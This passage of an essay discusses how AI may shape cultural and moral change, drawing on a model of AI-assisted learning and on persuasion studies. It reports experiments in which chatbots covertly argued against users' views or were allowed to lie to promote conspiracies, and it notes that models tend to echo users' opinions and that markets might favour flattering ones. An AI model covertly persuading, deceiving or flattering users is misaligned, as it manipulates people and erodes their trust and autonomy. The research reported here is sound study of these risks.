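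Recommendation systems already do much of the cultural selection. Many promote whatever keeps people watching, often angry moral content, and Brinkmann and colleagues cite research suggesting that this leads people to overestimate how much outrage others expect. Disapproval is the closest moral equivalent of a market price, so these systems may be making that signal less accurate. A woman who reads a hundred furious posts about neglected parents learns very little about what her neighbors think.

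### A model of learning with AI

Using AI can also help each person while slowing the progress of everyone together. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, show how with a mathematical model. In each generation, people try to copy the most skilled person they can find. A generation here is one round of learning, which could be much shorter than a human lifetime. A learner's new skill is a random draw:

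*z*′ ~ Gumbel(*z* − α, β),

where *z* is the skill of the person copied, α is the typical shortfall of a copy, and β is how much the copies vary. (A Gumbel distribution describes the best of several attempts.) Most learners end up worse than the person they copied, but in a large group a few end up better, and the next generation copies the best of them. If everyone in a group of *N* copies the same person, the best skill rises on average by

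β(ln *N* + 0.58) − α

per generation. Progress therefore depends on variety as well as accuracy, and variety matters more in a larger group.

Zhong and colleagues compare using AI as a *complement*, such as asking for suggestions on an essay but still writing it, with using it as a *substitute*, such as asking for the finished essay. In one comparison, complementary use reduces α by 20 percent and β by 5 percent, while substitute use halves both. The table applies these reductions to groups of 1,000 people in which everyone uses AI the same way from the start. The other numbers are invented: α is 7 and β is 1 without AI, and the first person copied has a skill of 100.

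| Generation | Average skill without AI | AI as complement | AI as substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.6 | 94.9 | 96.8 |
| 3 | 94.5 | 98.0 | 97.3 |
| 10 | 97.9 | 108.5 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 102.8 | 123.7 | 101.4 |

The substitute gives the best results at first, because its users make smaller mistakes. But it removes most of the lucky departures that later generations could build on, and by generation 20 even people without AI do better than its users. In Zhong and colleagues' own simulations, where only a tenth of the people used AI at the start, the complement population overtook the substitute population after 18 generations.

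People in the model also copy how others use AI, and are more likely to copy someone who is doing better than they are. When everyone mixes freely, users of both kinds can learn from the same experts, so substitute users do better on average in every round. Substitute use then spreads until everyone adopts it. Substitute users gain from the variety that other people produce but add little themselves, much as Vanberg's cheats profited from a town's reputation for honesty.

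Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups. At the start, one group had no AI users, a tenth of the second used AI as a complement, and a tenth of the third used it as a substitute. In one version, people chose someone from their own group to copy 85 percent of the time. Using AI as a complement eventually spread to all three groups, because the group that began with it had pulled ahead. Without groups, using AI as a substitute took over. In simulations with other settings, the complement spread only when people chose from their own group more than about 90 percent of the time.

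This result supports Hayek's theory of selection among groups, but it requires groups whose members learn mostly from one another, and Hanson thinks modern societies have largely stopped working that way. Groups would also become more alike if they all relied on the same AI model, even if their members never met.

Some evidence directly supports the assumption that AI makes people's work more similar. Zhong and colleagues cite observational research by Sourati and colleagues (2025) as evidence that text from AI models varies less than text from people. They also cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in which writers who got ideas from a model wrote stories that readers judged more creative but that resembled one another more. Such studies measure writing over a short period, and moral views might respond differently.

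Zhong and colleagues base their model on an older one that, they acknowledge, researchers often cite but have seldom tested directly. Their model includes only one AI system, whose effects never change, whereas in reality people compare several systems and developers can try to make the output more varied. They also allow that AI might speed up rounds of learning so much that culture would reach a very high level before it stalled. The model assumes that everybody can see who is most skilled. That is reasonable for essays or songs, but people often disagree about who lives well.

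### How far AI moves people's views

AI systems might also change values by persuading people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems changed people's minds more than world-championship debaters and professional canvassers did, and were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Their advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

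Open persuasion may be rare in ordinary life, though. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Since chatbots can't force anyone into an open argument, Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, agrees that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in real politics,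 even though every political campaign now has access to persuasive AI.

These findings are reassuring about secret campaigns but less so about norms. People seldom ask a chatbot to change their mind about economic policy, but they do ask what they owe their parents, and then the chatbot can discuss the question openly. Because the experiment compared the covert chatbot with an ordinary one, it also could not show whether ordinary chatbots are slowly moving all their users in the same direction. Nobody knows whether the effects accumulate. If opinion moved another point every eight weeks and none of the change faded, it would move 6.5 points a year.

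It also matters whether AI persuades people more easily of true things than of false ones. MacAskill's hope for moral progress rests partly on good arguments having some advantage over bad ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. When the instructions allowed lying, the models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and the truth had no consistent advantage.

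Other results were more encouraging. Later corrections reversed the false beliefs, and models that argued against a conspiracy caused more of the large changes of mind. Those models also greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote afterward, while models that argued for a conspiracy had little effect on the posts. So people may still filter out some falsehoods before passing them on. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Much of truth's advantage in these experiments came from decisions by the people who built or instructed the models.

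### Who writes the character of a model

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill says that a handful of people inside a few companies decide this. He expects AI to do more and more of the world's work, so that choosing its character will be like choosing the personality of most of the workforce.

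It is unclear whether a change in values that comes about this way is still undesigned. Hasnas's mark of a constructed order was a designated final decision maker. An AI company has one for the character of its models, but culture as a whole does not. The companies also don't fully control the results. Brinkmann and colleagues report that training on people's ratings has made some chatbots express stronger political views, which the developers did not intend, and that models tend to repeat the opinions their users state.

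By the definition used so far, the change is still undesigned, because nobody sets the overall outcome. But the definition matters less when only a few parties make the choices. If a thousand village priests each lean at random toward family care or nursing homes, their leanings will roughly cancel out. If four AI companies each lean at random, all four will lean the same way one time in eight, and this will affect many countries at once. Companies that train on similar data are likely to agree more often than that.

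Some companies' models also have more influence than others. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on about 19,000 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

MacAskill wants models to be more than tools without preaching one moral view, so he would give them mild "prosocial drives" to help people reflect and consider others. Suppose a man asks for help with a letter telling his sister that he won't share the care of their mother. A model that is only a tool would write the letter, while one with these drives might first ask whether he has talked to his sister. Wiblin objects that many people find this creepy, and would find it worse if they disliked the designers'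 values. A good friend might ask the same harmless question, but if a model asks it in ten million similar conversations, the people who wrote the model's character will have influenced what sons think they owe their families more than any preacher has.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes taking some of this power away from the companies. Permanent assemblies of citizens chosen by lot would issue binding statements of their communities' values, and new kinds of AI that affect culture would need approval before release. Sahoo wants the assemblies to act in advance because culture shapes what people want, which means people may not notice a loss after AI has changed them.

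This would be convened reflection with legal force, meant to keep people in charge of their culture. The danger Sahoo describes is real, but it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of mind. People who came to accept unmarried couples also ended up wanting something their grandparents would have regretted. An assembly that could block any AI product likely to have such an effect would have exclusive power over experiments, which Hayek objected to.

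### Koralus's case for decentralized inquiry

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues for AI that helps people decide without steering them toward an answer. He begins with *nudges*, which make one choice more likely without removing the others, as when an employer enrolls everyone in a pension plan but lets them leave. Sunstein defends nudges as unavoidable because people always choose in some setting, even if it is only a sunny day. He also doubts that settings that evolved deserve more trust than planned ones.

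Koralus's "Hayekian objection" is that markets and science have a claim to special status because they keep correcting themselves as many separate people respond to what they find, and that this matters more in the long run than how good their present results are. For much of the twentieth century, many employees could count on a pension tied to their salary, so they never learned to plan for retirement and were badly prepared when the pension system changed. Automatic enrollment helps people now, but it may leave them just as unprepared for the next change.

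An AI adviser could have this effect in every part of life, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". If it shows people only options that fit its designers' picture of the world, they get fewer chances to discover that the picture is wrong. Like Oakeshott's poet, people find out what they value partly by making decisions, so relying on the adviser would also leave them knowing less about their own values. Personal advice is also hard for the public to criticize because nobody else sees the same advice. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* adds Tocqueville's warning that people who let others make every choice gradually lose the ability to choose.

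Koralus would have AI ask questions, as Socrates did. It might ask a woman who is considering a nursing home for her father, "What does he dread most about leaving his house?" The AI's designers still influence her through its questions, but she can give an answer they didn't expect. Asking questions seems better than nudging, and it might get more people to test inherited answers, which too few do in Rogers' model. But markets and science are corrected by results, and good questions can't replace those. She can't know whether she chose well until her father has moved, and she may not know even then.

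### Whether AI could restore variety or end drift

Zhong and colleagues recommend training many specialized models on different data, so that groups differ and can learn from one another. Brinkmann and colleagues think machines might preserve ideas people would have dropped, because machines have different biases and more memory. If a Catholic charity, a Chinese city and a union of care workers each trained their own adviser, people could compare the kinds of families each adviser encouraged.

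The Cosmos Institute relies on people leaving systems that fail them. That works when users quickly notice the failure, as when a model gets the bus times wrong. But a daughter who neglects her father may prefer a model that tells her she has done enough. She can switch to it in a minute, while the harm to him takes years to appear. Competition would then produce a variety of models but favor those that flatter their users. It would work better if people could see how each model's users and their families were doing ten years later, but someone would have to organize the collection of that information.

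Hanson is hopeful for a different reason. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he observes that most people don't want markets to run much more of human life but seem willing to let them run the world of AI. Competition for profit could then eliminate badly adapted AI cultures and so end cultural drift. He thinks this could fail if people love AIs enough to protect them from competition, or fear them enough to force them to follow human culture.

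A reader asks why anyone would want this, since the obvious adaptation for an AI culture is to do without people. The reader also complains that the meaning of "adaptive" keeps changing. An AI is adaptive in a market if it makes money for its owner, a culture is adaptive if it spreads, and a human custom may be adaptive because its followers have more children. Success in one sense need not bring success in the others. The objection is a good one because, even if Hanson is right, selection would improve the norms of AI systems, and nobody has shown that people would benefit.

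In *the end of culture*, Hanson now proposes to replace accidental variation and selection in human culture with "deliberate steering", which is close to the opposite of leaving it alone. People would learn to manage cultures, perhaps starting with those of companies, and would build governments that can achieve the goals they are given. They would also have to care more about whether their culture is adaptive, which he considers the hardest part. They might use markets to estimate the future success of small groups. Leaders would earn rewards when their group's estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell.

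One of Hanson's readers replies that a modern society can't easily decide who should steer or what should count as adaptation, whereas a company can define its members and aims. His markets might predict which groups will last, but people would first have to agree that lasting is what they want most.
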